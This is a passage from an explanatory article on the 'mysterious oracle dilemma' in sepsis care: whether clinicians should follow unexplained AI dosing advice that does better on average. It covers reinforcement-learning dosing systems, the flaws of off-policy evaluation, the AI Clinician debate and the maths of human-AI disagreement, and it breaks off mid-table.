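# The mysterious oracle dilemma: when clinicians should follow or override unexplained advice from AI that does better on average

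## The dilemma and where it comes from

The mysterious oracle dilemma arises when an artificial intelligence (AI) system recommends treatments that lead to better results on average than clinicians' own choices, but gives no reasons for them and is sometimes wrong for the patient at hand. A clinician who disagrees with the system must either follow or override it, and cannot tell from the system's display or the patient which would be better. Researchers at Imperial College London named the dilemma while studying drug doses for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

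Take an 84-year-old woman who came into hospital last night with a urinary infection that has spread to her blood. She is now in intensive care, drowsy and confused. Her blood pressure is 84/50 even though she has taken in 3.5 litres more fluid than she has lost, and her kidneys are producing almost no urine. Her doctor plans to give her 70 ml of intravenous fluid an hour and a low dose of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, at 0.09 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. Then an AI system's recommendation appears on a bedside screen. It recommends, without giving a reason, 5 ml of fluid an hour and 0.75 micrograms of noradrenaline per kilogram per minute, about eight times the planned dose.

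Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Human Safety Net*, devised this patient and both pairs of doses for a simulated intensive care unit. They meant the smaller noradrenaline dose as an example of safe advice and the larger one as dangerous. Their screen showed explanations, which the case here leaves out. On a real ward, the recommendation isn't labelled safe or dangerous. The doctor sees a dose that looks far too high, recommended by a system that is supposed to choose doses better than doctors do.

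### Why there is no right dose to look up

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood vessels widen and leak, blood pressure falls, and too little blood reaches the kidneys, brain and gut. Doctors restore circulation mainly with intravenous fluids, which refill the vessels, and vasopressors, usually noradrenaline first, which tighten them. Excess fluid collects in the lungs, while too much vasopressor makes the heart pump against severely constricted vessels. When fluids alone can no longer maintain blood pressure, the patient is in septic shock. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) puts hospital mortality at that stage above 40%.

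Despite these stakes, the international guidelines give a firm rule only for the start of treatment. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggest at least 30 ml of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours. For patients whose organs still receive too little blood after that, they suggest either a generous or a sparing fluid strategy, depending on the patient, and rate the evidence as low in certainty. The blood pressure target is also open to argument. For people aged 65 and over in septic shock, the guidelines suggest an initial mean arterial pressure (roughly, the average over a heartbeat) of 60 to 65 mmHg. The woman's is about 61, so a doctor could reasonably conclude that she needs no noradrenaline yet, or could point to her failing urine output and start it at once.

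Trials have not settled whether early septic shock is better treated with more fluid or with earlier vasopressors. In *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock*, Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,000 patients either to less fluid with early vasopressors or to more fluid with later vasopressors. Patients in both groups spent a median of 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital. Fluid on the lungs was less common with early vasopressors (0.6% against 5.0%). The equal medians could mean that the choice hardly matters for anyone, or that some patients do better on one strategy and some on the other, so the gains and losses cancel. In the second case, a system that could identify which strategy suits which patients would be useful.

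*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), the final version of the simulation study, found that the doses 38 intensive care doctors first chose for identical patients varied widely.

### How a system arrives at a dose

In reinforcement learning, a system learns which actions lead to the best long-run results. A chess program can learn by playing, but nobody can let a program try out doses on dying patients, so a sepsis system learns from records of what doctors gave and how their patients fared. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented the best-known example, the AI Clinician, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018).

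The method needs a description of the patient, a list of possible actions and a way of keeping score. The AI Clinician takes 48 items from the patient's record, such as age, vital signs and blood results, and sorts the patient into one of 750 groups, or states. An action is a band of fluid dose combined with a band of vasopressor dose for the next four hours. The score, or reward, comes at the end: a bonus if the patient survives and a penalty if not. From the records the system then estimates a value for each action in each state. In simplified form:

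Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

Q(s, a) is the value of giving dose a to a patient in state s. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability, estimated from past patients, of moving to state s′ after that dose, and V(s′) is the value of the best dose available in s′. The sum runs over all possible next states. At the end of a patient's record, V is the reward, for example +100 for survival and −100 for death, and the calculation works backwards from those final scores, step by step, to the early decisions.

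Suppose, using made-up numbers, that after dose A, 70% of patients like this one move to a state worth 60 and 30% to a state worth −20. Dose A is then worth 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 20 = 36. After dose B, the split is 80% to 20%, so B is worth 44, and the system displays B as its recommendation. That recommendation is based on a comparison of later outcomes among patients whom the program placed in the same group as this woman, not on a theory of her heart or kidneys that a doctor could dispute.

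Such advice can depart from normal practice and still be better, mainly because the system is rewarded for a different outcome from the ones doctors monitor. A doctor at the bedside watches blood pressure and urine output from hour to hour. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, argue that clinicians often balance short-term and long-term goals badly: extra fluid improves the next reading but may harm the organs over the following days. They gave their system no blood pressure target and rewarded it for survival at 90 days. If they are right about clinicians, the advice of a system trained this way should differ from clinicians' decisions quite often.

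The designers limited the system to doses that doctors had given fairly frequently, but some of its advice would still look unusual. In 513 of the 750 states, it recommended a dose that doctors had chosen more than 5% of the time. In the remaining third or so, doctors had chosen the recommended dose at most 5% of the time. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* compared doctors' recorded doses with those of several learned policies. The doctors avoided vasopressors about 85% of the time and gave neither treatment about 25% of the time. Every learned policy withheld both treatments less often than the doctors did.

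The same system also produces bad advice. Habli and colleagues point out that the AI Clinician uses only the patient's present state, not how the patient got there, so it may recommend abrupt jumps in vasopressor dose. The clinician also has private information, meaning relevant facts that the AI lacks. For example, hospital computers do not record the fluid a patient loses through sweat and breath, and the system might recommend more fluid when the doctor can see that the patient is already waterlogged. A startling dose may therefore come from a pattern that no doctor has noticed or from a missing fact, and the recommendation looks the same in both cases.

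### The phrase

The phrase "mysterious oracle dilemma" comes from the discussion section of the 2025 paper, in a passage where Festor and colleagues defend their decision to label some doses safe and others unsafe. They anticipate the objection that these labels are subjective, since sepsis treatment has no ground truth and an extreme dose might suit an unusual patient. They reply that they designed the unsafe doses to seem inappropriate to most clinicians, and that an independent panel of intensive care specialists checked the scenarios.

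But that reply raises a difficulty. These systems are meant to improve on current care, so they will sometimes recommend something the clinical team would not have done, possibly without explanation. The "oracle" is a system whose recommendations "on average lead to better outcomes but might occasionally be suboptimal", and whose users get no context for them. The quoted passage describes a prospect more than a finding, since the researchers made up the recommendations in their experiment and there was no record of better outcomes for anyone to weigh.

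They advise clinicians to think critically about how reasonable a recommendation is, and so separate new and superior ideas from harmful ones. All of this was already in the 2023 preprint. The 2025 version adds that the dilemma touches on philosophical debates about epistemic authority and testimony, and deserves more discussion. An epistemic authority is someone whose judgement we have reason to adopt because they are better placed to know. Testimony is what we learn by taking someone's word for it. Both ideas come from thinking about people, and it is a real question whether they apply to a program that can't answer questions.

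The call for critical thinking is reasonable but hard to apply. Doctors judge whether a dose is reasonable by their training, guidelines and experience, all of which reflect the current practice that the system is meant to improve on. This helps them catch absurd advice, but it may also lead them to reject advice that is unusual because it is better.

Habli and colleagues had described a similar dilemma in 2020, without using this name. The system adds little if clinicians take the time to form their own view of every case, but clinicians who accept its advice blindly give up control over decisions for which they are still accountable.

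### Surprising, suboptimal and unsafe

Part of the confusion comes from treating "surprising", "suboptimal" and "unsafe" as degrees of the same thing. Advice is surprising if it differs from what the particular doctor expected. It is suboptimal if another available action would be better for this patient, whether or not the advice is dangerous. It is unsafe if it is likely to cause serious harm, which in the Imperial experiment meant an extreme under- or overdose.

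In another of the 2023 scenarios, the safe recommendation could surprise a doctor more than the unsafe one. A 29-year-old man has a flesh-destroying infection, a pulse of 132 and a blood pressure of 89/53. Many doctors would give more fluid. The recommendation that the researchers classed as safe is to give none and modestly increase his noradrenaline. The man has already retained 7.5 litres, his oxygen needs are rising, and surgeons will probably give him more fluid during surgery. The recommendation classed as unsafe, 377 ml of fluid an hour with the noradrenaline cut almost to nothing, would look more conventional to a doctor who noticed only the fluid.

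Suboptimal advice can also be unsurprising. If the system recommends the customary dose and that dose is wrong for this patient, the clinician and the system agree and the mistake goes unnoticed. The dilemma arises in disagreement cases, where the clinician's own choice, made before seeing the AI's, differs from it.

Moderately suboptimal advice is the hardest of the three to deal with. A specialist can often recognise an unsafe dose from general knowledge, as with the eightfold noradrenaline dose. But suppose the screen had shown 0.18 micrograms for the 84-year-old, twice her doctor's plan. She would receive one dose or the other, so nobody could see how she would have done on the alternative.

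### Two ways to be wrong

A clinician facing unexplained advice can follow it when it is wrong (over-reliance) or reject it when it is right (under-reliance). *Impact and Safety of AI in Decision Making in the ICU*, Imperial College London's registry entry for the simulation study, mentions both earlier research in which clinicians frequently ignored AI alerts and the danger of excessive trust.

Reducing either error increases the other, because the clinician has to sort the advice by some visible sign, and the signs are imperfect. Suppose a doctor overrides the system whenever its recommended dose is more than double the planned one. Some harmful doses will still get through, so the doctor tightens the rule and overrides at one and a half times. That stops more harmful doses but also more good ones, because a system that improves on practice will often do so by recommending an unexpected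 dose. Loosening the rule has the opposite effect. A doctor who always follows the system uses all of its good advice but catches none of its errors, and one who never follows it gets no benefit from it.

Festor and colleagues report that the Imperial doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The 29% shows that vigilance also blocks some safe advice, but it doesn't measure exactly how much good advice was lost, because "safe" meant only that the dose was not extreme, and a safe dose can still be worse than the doctor's own. Urging clinicians in general to trust the system more, or to trust it less, only trades one error for the other, since they either follow more bad advice or reject more good advice. To reduce both errors, a clinician needs something that separates good advice from bad better than surprise does, such as a fact about the patient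 that the system lacks.

Wrongly following the AI is also easier to notice than wrongly overriding it. If the woman receives eight times the planned noradrenaline and her heart fails, everyone will ask about the dose. But if her doctor overrides a recommendation that would have saved her, she dies of septic shock, as many patients do, and no one has an obvious reason to investigate.

### Where the dilemma applies

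The dilemma fits treatment advice whose correctness nobody can check quickly. Sepsis dosing is close to a pure case. A higher blood pressure reading soon shows that noradrenaline is working, but it is little evidence about whether this dose improves the patient's chances of being alive in three months. A recommendation without an explanation is also an ordinary design. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a 2026 study of AI support for sepsis decisions, built several kinds of display and described the direct treatment recommendation as the most consistent with conventional systems.

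It fits less well where the AI reports a finding that someone can confirm. If a program marks a spot on a chest scan, a radiologist can look again, ask a colleague or order another test. The program may be as opaque as a dosing system, but the doctor doesn't have to rely on it alone. *Pros and Cons of Buying an Oracular AI System*, an undated article for hospital managers, defines an "oracular" system as one that errs no more than once in twenty answers and explains little or nothing, and gives mammogram analysis as its example. That definition assumes that someone can count the errors. Follow-up and biopsies make this possible for mammograms, but there is no such count for sepsis doses.

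The dilemma therefore depends on whether the AI's output can be checked, which is not always determined by whether it concerns diagnosis or treatment. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026), a review, describes a model that predicted patients' fluid requirements on their second day in intensive care with 77.8% accuracy. That accuracy could be measured by comparing the predictions with what patients received that day. A recommendation about what they *should* receive has no comparable record to be checked against. Some diagnostic output is also hard to check. When an imaging program forecasts a cancer not yet visible on the scan, the radiologist can't confirm it by looking again, and the doctor who must decide whether to act on it is in much the same position as the one at the woman's bedside.

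## Checking that the system really does better than clinicians

The doctor treating the 84-year-old woman has one reason to take a startling dose seriously, which is the claim that the system chooses doses better than doctors do. If that claim is false, there is no dilemma, and the doctor can give the planned 0.09 micrograms. Nobody can test the claim at the bedside, so the hospital has to test it before installing the system.

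### Better at what, for whom, and than whom

The outcome in a study may not be the one the patient cares about. The company Clairyon (2026) announced that its AI agent had improved sepsis care in a randomised trial at two emergency departments. The agent reads patients' records, checks whether staff met SEP-1, a US quality measure for early sepsis treatment, and sends the doctors feedback. Compliance was 82.9% with the agent and 70.1% without it, but these figures don't show whether more patients survived. The choice of outcome matters even more when a system learns from it. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, warn that a system rewarded only for hitting blood pressure targets may do long-term harm by giving too much vasopressor.

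It also matters which patients the system was tested on. The AI Clinician learned from 17,083 admissions to five intensive care units at one American teaching hospital, and its designers then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American hospitals. That is a broad test, but Komorowski and colleagues excluded every hospital whose data they doubted. They found more than 10,000 different free-text labels for noradrenaline prescriptions in the test database. A hospital with messy records, or one in another country, would have to assume that its own patients respond in the same way. Gottesman and colleagues add that a learned rule may stop working where it once worked if standard treatment changes.

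The result of a comparison also depends on whether the clinicians were specialists or trainees, and on whether they had as much information as the system. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that their system, the AI Clinician, had some laboratory values that doctors would not have had when making their decisions. Any advantage from having those values early would disappear on a real ward, where they would not yet be available to the system either.

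### Estimating deaths under a rule nobody followed

The kind of study matters most. The cheapest kind is off-policy evaluation, which means estimating from old records how patients would have fared under a treatment rule that was not in use. The usual method, importance sampling, relies on the patients whom doctors happened to treat as the AI would have done. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the weight that each patient receives. For a single decision it is:

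w = (probability of the action under the AI's rule) ÷ (probability of the action under the doctors' practice)

Multiplying each patient's outcome by w and averaging over all patients gives the estimate.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 similar patients who each needed one dosing decision, doctors gave 100 a high dose, and 10 died. They gave the other 900 a low dose, and 180 died. Overall mortality was 19%. An AI system now recommends the high dose for everyone.

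For a patient who had the high dose, the AI's probability of choosing that dose is 1 and the doctors' was 0.1, so the weight is 1 ÷ 0.1, or 10. For each of the 900 patients who had the low dose, the weight is 0 ÷ 0.9, or zero, so they don't affect the estimate. The ten deaths among high-dose patients therefore count as 100 deaths per 1,000 patients, and the system appears to cut mortality from 19% to 10%.

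That estimate depends on an effective sample size of 100 patients. (When the weights are unequal, statisticians often calculate this size as (Σw)² ÷ Σw², which also gives 100 here.) Only ten of these patients died, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%.

Chance is the smaller problem. Suppose that half the low-dose patients were frail in a way that nobody recorded, and that no high-dose patient was:

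| Patients | Number | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| High dose, not frail | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Low dose, not frail | 450 | 45 | 10% |
| Low dose, frail | 450 | 135 | 30% |

Among patients who were not frail, the dose made no difference. If it makes none to frail patients either, 190 of the 1,000 will die under the AI's rule, the same number as before. The apparent gain came entirely from selection, because doctors had given the high dose only to patients who were not frail. The death rate could even rise above 19%, since the high dose might harm frail patients and none in the records had received it.

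A bigger database would not correct the estimate. With a million patients treated in the same way, it would still be 10%, only with a narrower margin of error. Recording frailty would help, but mainly by exposing the problem. The doctors never give frail patients the high dose, so the calculation would require dividing by a probability of zero. Statisticians call a factor like frailty, which affects both the treatment and the outcome, a confounder. Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can establish that the records contain every confounder. Someone who knows the disease has to make that judgement.

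### Ten decisions in a row

Sepsis treatment involves a new decision every few hours. A patient's weight for the whole stay is the product of the weights for each decision, so if the AI always recommends a single dose, the weight falls to zero as soon as the clinician gives a different one.

Suppose that doctors choose the AI's dose 80% of the time, independently at each decision. After ten decisions, about 11% of the records (0.8¹⁰) still match the AI's choices, or 107 patients in 1,000. If doctors choose the AI's dose half the time, about one record in 1,000 still matches. That patient has a weight of 1,024, so whether they lived or died determines the estimate.

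In 2018 Gottesman and colleagues trained a sepsis system on records from the same hospital that supplied the AI Clinician's training data, and evaluated it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 of them had a weight above zero and so counted toward the estimate, because the others' treatment departed from the learned rule. Even a rule that always picked the doctors' most common choice left only 167. The patients who matched the learned rule also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients. Larger weights on long stays can in principle correct for this, but only if some long stays match the rule.

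Guidelines published in 2019 conclude that learning from patient records is most reliable for refining existing practice and less reliable for discovering new treatments. This is a problem for doctors facing the dilemma, because they most need evidence of how well the system performs when its advice departs from normal practice. In those cases, the records contain the fewest patients who received what the AI recommends.

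### The AI Clinician and its critics

The claim that the AI Clinician does better than clinicians rests on this method. Its designers built 500 versions, which sorted patients into states differently but chose from the same 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose bands. They kept the version with the highest cautious estimate of its value (the lower end of the 95% confidence range). The highest of 500 estimates tends to be too high, so they then tested that version on the second, separate database.

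There, the doctors' treatment had a median estimated value of 56.9 and the AI's had 84.5, on a scale from −100 for death to +100 for survival. If a score reflects the balance of survivors and deaths, those values correspond to mortality of roughly 22% and 8%. The conversion is crude (16.4% of these patients actually died in hospital), but it shows roughly how large the claimed benefit is. Komorowski and colleagues noted that 10 to 15 years of searching for new treatments to reduce sepsis deaths had failed. It would be extraordinary for a computer to more than halve mortality by adjusting two familiar treatments, so an estimate that large is some reason to suspect the method.

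Their second piece of evidence was that patients whose actual doses came closest to the AI's recommendations died least often. Mortality rose the further the dose departed from the recommendation in either direction, which makes a U on a graph. Gottesman and colleagues had already found the same U for their own sepsis system and for two obviously bad rules, one that picked doses at random and one that never treated anybody. Sicker patients receive bigger doses and die more often. Since most of the dose bands lie close to zero, a large gap between the given and the recommended dose usually means a large dose, and so a very sick patient. Komorowski, Faisal and Celi, three of the AI Clinician's designers, were among the researchers who published this warning.

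The same team retrained the system on the same data with the same algorithm, changing only the random starting point for sorting patients into 100 groups. The new versions agreed with the first on just 26% of treatment choices. Some of the system's apparent insight into a particular patient may therefore be an accident of how the program grouped patients.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) criticised the paper in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They found that a rule of giving no drugs to anyone scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions, and they blamed importance sampling. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors, but the patient gets almost no weight in the AI's score if the AI would have done something different. A system can therefore score well by disagreeing with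 doctors in hard cases because, in their words, it "does not get graded on the tough cases".

Komorowski and colleagues replied that the comparison with the no-drug rule was unfair because the rule's score came only from the healthiest patients, who needed no drugs. They argued that the same bias had not driven their own result, since the AI would then have mostly recommended doing nothing. It recommended vasopressors 30% of the time in the test hospitals, where doctors had used them 17% of the time. They also argued that importance sampling does not favour the AI, because it ignores cases where the AI and doctors disagreed, whichever was right.

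The first part of the reply is correct that the AI Clinician had not learned to withhold treatment. But it is also an admission that the method can give a bad rule a high score by comparing different patients. The AI's score came from the same method, and a rule can match an unusual group of patients without resembling "no drugs". *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) describes the same fault with a never-treat rule, and leaves statistical off-policy evaluation out of its own sepsis work. The second database guards against a system that has merely memorised one hospital's patients, but the same selection can recur there because doctors everywhere treat sicker people differently.

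On other points, the designers had the stronger argument. Jeter and colleagues had rebuilt the system using data from 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors, and showed that their version left one patient's low blood pressure untreated for hours. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model and a single patient, whose own doctors had also tolerated very low pressure for more than ten hours. They also reported that their simulation of the doctors' treatment predicted 22.47% mortality, close to the actual 22.5%. This match confirms that the model can reproduce what doctors did, but not what would happen if they did something else.

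They never presented the system as finished. In the 2019 reply, they called it "nowhere near ready as a medical device" and said it needed prospective testing, meaning tests on new patients during their treatment.

### Four-hour blocks

One of Jeter and colleagues' criticisms of the AI Clinician has become more persuasive since they made it. The system summarises each patient's data in four-hour blocks, but noradrenaline, a vasopressor, works almost at once. Within one block, a patient's blood pressure can crash and a doctor can restore it with the drug. The summary may then show normal blood pressure and a dose of vasopressor, and a program could learn from this to give vasopressors to people who don't need them.

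In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) tested how sorting patient data into blocks of time affects systems that learn insulin dosing. In real intensive care records, they looked for glucose readings that had prompted a change in the insulin dose. When a reading and the dose change fell into the same block, sorting reversed their apparent order in over 70% of pairs. They then trained systems on data from 30 simulated patients with type 1 diabetes and had the systems treat the simulated patients. Every system trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the treatment it had learned from. Retrospective evaluation on the block data had predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the systems achieved.

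When Frost and colleagues kept the original, uneven timing, the retrospective estimates were fairly accurate. So off-policy evaluation can work, at least in a simulation where the "doctor" was a program with no bedside impressions to act on.

A related mistake is common in sepsis research. According to Newsbeast's *Όταν η AI μπερδεύει το παρελθόν με το μέλλον*, a Greek news report, Shengpu Tang of Emory University and co-workers found that most reinforcement learning papers on sepsis from the past decade, including their own, had misaligned their data in time. The systems therefore used later information to interpret earlier events, and the evaluations didn't reveal the error because their data was misaligned in the same way. Tang's team estimated that such systems would over- or undertreat in nearly half of patient states. In the team's simulations, correcting the timing lowered mortality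 by 8% to 10%, which suggests that better systems are possible.

### Testing on live patients

Few groups have tested these systems on anything other than historical records. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies, published between 2016 and 2026, of systems that learned from past data in this way. Of these, 45 relied on historical data alone, two used a simulator, and three ran a prospective human trial, one of them on insulin dosing.

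Habli and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the AI Clinician's developers were still evaluating it without following its advice, and that they envisaged prospective trials. The 2025 Imperial simulation also didn't test whether the system did better than clinicians, because the recommendations were invented. Festor and colleagues told the doctors taking part that the system had done well on past data but that nobody had tested it prospectively.

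OVISS, a newer retrospective study, examined when to start vasopressin, another vasopressor, in septic shock. With more than 14,000 patients, it also projected a large benefit, with its model lowering the odds of death by 19% if followed (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). *ABC'S of AI*, a 2026 guide to help clinicians read such research, uses an E-value of 1.46 to illustrate how fragile such a result can be. An E-value measures how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain a result away. Here, a factor that raised both the chance of the treatment and the risk of the outcome about one and a half times could do so, and frailty in the worked example tripled the risk of death.

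Festor and colleagues also mention an alert system for acute kidney injury that performed well on past data but worsened patients' outcomes when clinicians used it. An accurate alert can still prompt the wrong response or distract staff from other patients, and neither effect appears in past data.

Sepsis alerts have better evidence than sepsis dosing. COMPOSER, a system at UC San Diego, monitors more than 150 items in the patient's record and alerts a nurse to possible sepsis. Ya Libnan's *When every minute matters* (2026) describes a study of 6,217 adults treated before and after two emergency departments introduced it. Estimated hospital mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower with the system, a relative fall of 17%. Because the study counted deaths among patients treated while the system was in use, it is much stronger evidence than any off-policy estimate. However, other things may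 have changed over the same period. COMPOSER also leaves the choice of treatment to the doctor, so its success is not evidence that a computer can pick a better dose.

### Language models against doctors

General-purpose language models now often beat doctors on tests of diagnosis, and claims that "AI outperforms doctors" frequently refer to these results. A Harvard study gave OpenAI's o1 model and doctors the same written information about 76 patients at a Boston emergency department. Eastern Eye's *AI does better than doctors at diagnosing emergencies, finds new study* reports that at the first stage, when little was known, the model made the right diagnosis in 67% of cases and the doctors in 50% to 55%. With more detail, the model reached 82% and the doctors 70% to 79%.

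The result is impressive, and o1 is an old model by the standards of late 2026. However, the study measured accuracy on cases, and the model's answers didn't change how any patient was treated. The doctors also worked from text alone, which made the comparison even but left out what a doctor learns by looking at a patient. That is often the private information that would justify an override.

The study also compared treatment plans, and the gap there was much wider, with 89% for the model and 34% for the doctors. This comparison is closer to the sepsis problem, but the scores measure how well a plan meets the graders' standard of good care, not whether patients who followed it would have lived longer. A system that had found a better noradrenaline dose than accepted practice recommends might well lose marks for it.

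### From a retrospective estimate to a randomised trial

For a hospital deciding how much to believe, the evidence runs roughly from weakest to strongest as follows:

| Evidence | Example | What it licenses |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from old records | AI Clinician, OVISS | Choosing which treatment rule to test next |
| Performance on written cases or simulated patients | Harvard emergency study | Confidence in that task, and a case for a clinical study |
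| Silent running on a live ward, with the advice hidden from staff | | Confidence that the system copes with live data, and a count of disagreements |
| Before-and-after study of patients' outcomes | COMPOSER | Cautious use while better evidence comes in |
| Randomised trial of how staff deliver care | Clairyon's agent | A claim about that part of care |
| Randomised trial of deaths or disability | | A claim of average superiority, for similar patients and hospitals |

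The order in the middle of this ranking is debatable. A before-and-after study of deaths measures the right outcome with a weak design. A hospital that was sure the SEP-1 checklist saves lives could reasonably prefer a randomised trial, even one that measured only compliance with the checklist.

Only the last kind of study establishes the premise of the dilemma, and even then it matters what is being compared. Most such trials would compare doctors who see the AI's advice with doctors who don't. If patients did better when their doctors saw the advice, that would support giving doctors the advice and leaving them free to override it, but it would not show that the doctors should have overridden it less.

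These trials also have to be very large. Researchers need about 6,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 20% to 18%. The 2026 trial of early vasopressors by Peake and colleagues had 1,000 patients in total. The advice can change the outcome only where it differs from what the doctor would have done without it. In the AI Clinician's test data, doctors were already giving close to the recommended vasopressor dose 58% of the time, so any benefit from changing that dose would have to come from the other 42%.

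## What a better average implies for one patient

Suppose a hospital knew, from the kind of evidence that the AI Clinician lacks, that its system chose better than its doctors on average. The doctor treating the 84-year-old woman would still have to decide about the 0.75 micrograms of noradrenaline. The average includes all the patients for whom the doctor and the system would have chosen the same treatment, but the doctor needs to know how well the system does when they disagree. For simple questions, this can be calculated from the averages.

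### Who is right when they disagree

Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient needs a vasopressor within the next hour, and assume that it has a right answer which somebody eventually learns. The AI is right for 90% of patients and clinicians are right for 80%. If their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely, 100 patients divide like this:

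| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right** | 72 | 8 |
| **Clinician wrong** | 18 | 2 |

The AI and the doctor disagree about 26 patients, and the AI is right about 18 of them, or 69%. So although the AI is wrong for one patient in ten overall, it is wrong in nearly a third of the cases where the doctor disagrees with it.

The same reasoning gives a general formula. With only two possible answers, exactly one party is right whenever they disagree. Let x be the share of patients for whom only the AI is right, and y the share for whom only the clinician is. The rate of disagreement is x + y. The AI's lead in accuracy is x − y, because the cases that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Adding the two and halving gives x, and dividing x by the rate of disagreement gives:

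P(AI right, given disagreement) = 1/2 + (AI accuracy − clinician accuracy) ÷ (2 × rate of disagreement)

In the example, that is 0.5 + 0.10 ÷ 0.52, or 0.69. The result is always above one half if the AI is more accurate than the clinician. So for yes-or-no questions, an AI that does better on average is also right in most of their disagreements, taken together.

Errors are seldom independent, though. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, give several reasons why clinicians and language models may fail on the same patients. Some cases are hard for anyone, and a model trained on text that doctors wrote may reproduce their habits of thought. Suppose that both are wrong for 5% of patients, rather than the 2% expected if their errors were independent. Then only the AI is wrong for 5%, and only the clinician is wrong for 15%. They disagree in 20% of cases, and the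 AI is right in 75% of those. If every AI error fell on a patient whom the clinician also got wrong, they would disagree in 10% of cases and the AI would be right every time. If they shared no errors, the AI would be right in 67% of disagreements. With the same two accuracies, the figure can therefore be anywhere from 67% to 100%, depending on how many errors they share.

Shared errors therefore strengthen the case for following the AI when it disagrees, but they also leave more patients whose wrong treatment nobody questions. Amoei and colleagues want each hospital to count how often clinician and model are both wrong on its own cases before it buys a system. In their worked example, only the clinician is wrong in 8% of cases, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%, which is about twice what independence would produce. If each case is a yes-or-no question, the model is right in 8 of every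 14 disagreements, or 57%, so its two-point lead in overall accuracy makes it only slightly more likely than the clinician to be right when they disagree.

Measured figures are similar. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten sets of yes-or-no judgements, four of them medical and the rest on subjects such as fake videos and hotel reviews. People and AI disagreed in about a third of cases, and the AI was right in about 62% of those. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) tabulated seven studies of doctors reading scans, heart traces and endoscopy videos. By its counts, the AI was right in 56% to 68% of disagreements in the four studies where it was more accurate than the doctors, though the AI in those four was simulated. The share is higher where the AI is much more accurate. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity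 Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that on most of its general test sets, including hard science questions, only the AI was right far more often than only the human was.

All these figures require the clinician and the AI to answer without seeing each other's answers. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which a language model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second, and in 3% when it answered first. A hospital that tested its system by having the AI answer second would record little disagreement and learn little from the test.

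Even when the AI is right in most disagreements, a doctor may do better than always following it by choosing which ones to override. Campagner and colleagues prove that when the AI is more accurate than the doctor, and the doctor never changes an answer they agree on, the two together outperform the AI alone only if more than half of the doctor's overrides are right. In the example with 26 disagreements, a doctor who overrides every time gets 80 patients right, and one who never does gets 90. A doctor who overrides ten times and is right in six of them gets 92. To achieve this, the doctor has to identify disagreements in which they are more likely to be right than they are on average.

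### When there are more than two answers

A noradrenaline dose is not a yes-or-no matter. The woman's doctor plans 0.09 micrograms, the screen shows 0.75, and the best dose might be 0.2. Once both parties can be wrong in different ways, the formula needs another term. If z is the share of patients for whom they disagree and neither is right, then:

P(AI right, given disagreement) = 1/2 + (AI accuracy − clinician accuracy − z) ÷ (2 × rate of disagreement)

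If z is larger than the AI's lead, the result drops below one half. With the AI Clinician's 25 dose combinations, z could be very large. Suppose such a system picks the best combination for 40% of patients and doctors pick it for 30%, with independent errors and wrong choices that never coincide. They disagree about 88 patients in 100. The AI is right about 28 of them, the doctor about 18, and neither about 42. Because the AI is more accurate overall, it is still right more often than the doctor when they disagree, but its advice in those cases is usually not the best available.

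The doctor has to give some dose, so which of the two choices is better matters more than whether either is perfect. Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, compared the AI's plan with the doctor's in 461 visits to an American online urgent care clinic. The plans differed in some respect in 43% of visits. Experienced physicians scored both on a four-point scale from optimal to potentially harmful. The AI's plan scored higher in 20.8% of all visits and the doctor's in 11.3%, so when the scores differed, the AI's plan was the better one about 65% of the time. In another 5% of visits, both plans were inadequate or both were potentially harmful.

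That 65% probably overstates the system's performance. K Health, which makes the system, paid for the study, and its employees helped run the scoring. The physicians who scored the plans knew which were the AI's and did not know how the patients fared. The doctors at the clinic could also have seen the AI's advice before deciding, so these are not strictly disagreement cases. Still, few studies have compared whole treatment plans for real patients in this way.

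### Why this patient may be different

Figures like 65% or 69% describe disagreement cases as a group. The right figure for the woman in intensive care could be much higher or lower, to begin with because the AI may be weaker for patients like her. Zeltzer and colleagues' results varied a great deal with the patient's complaint:

| Symptoms | AI's plan better | Doctor's plan better | AI's share of the differences |
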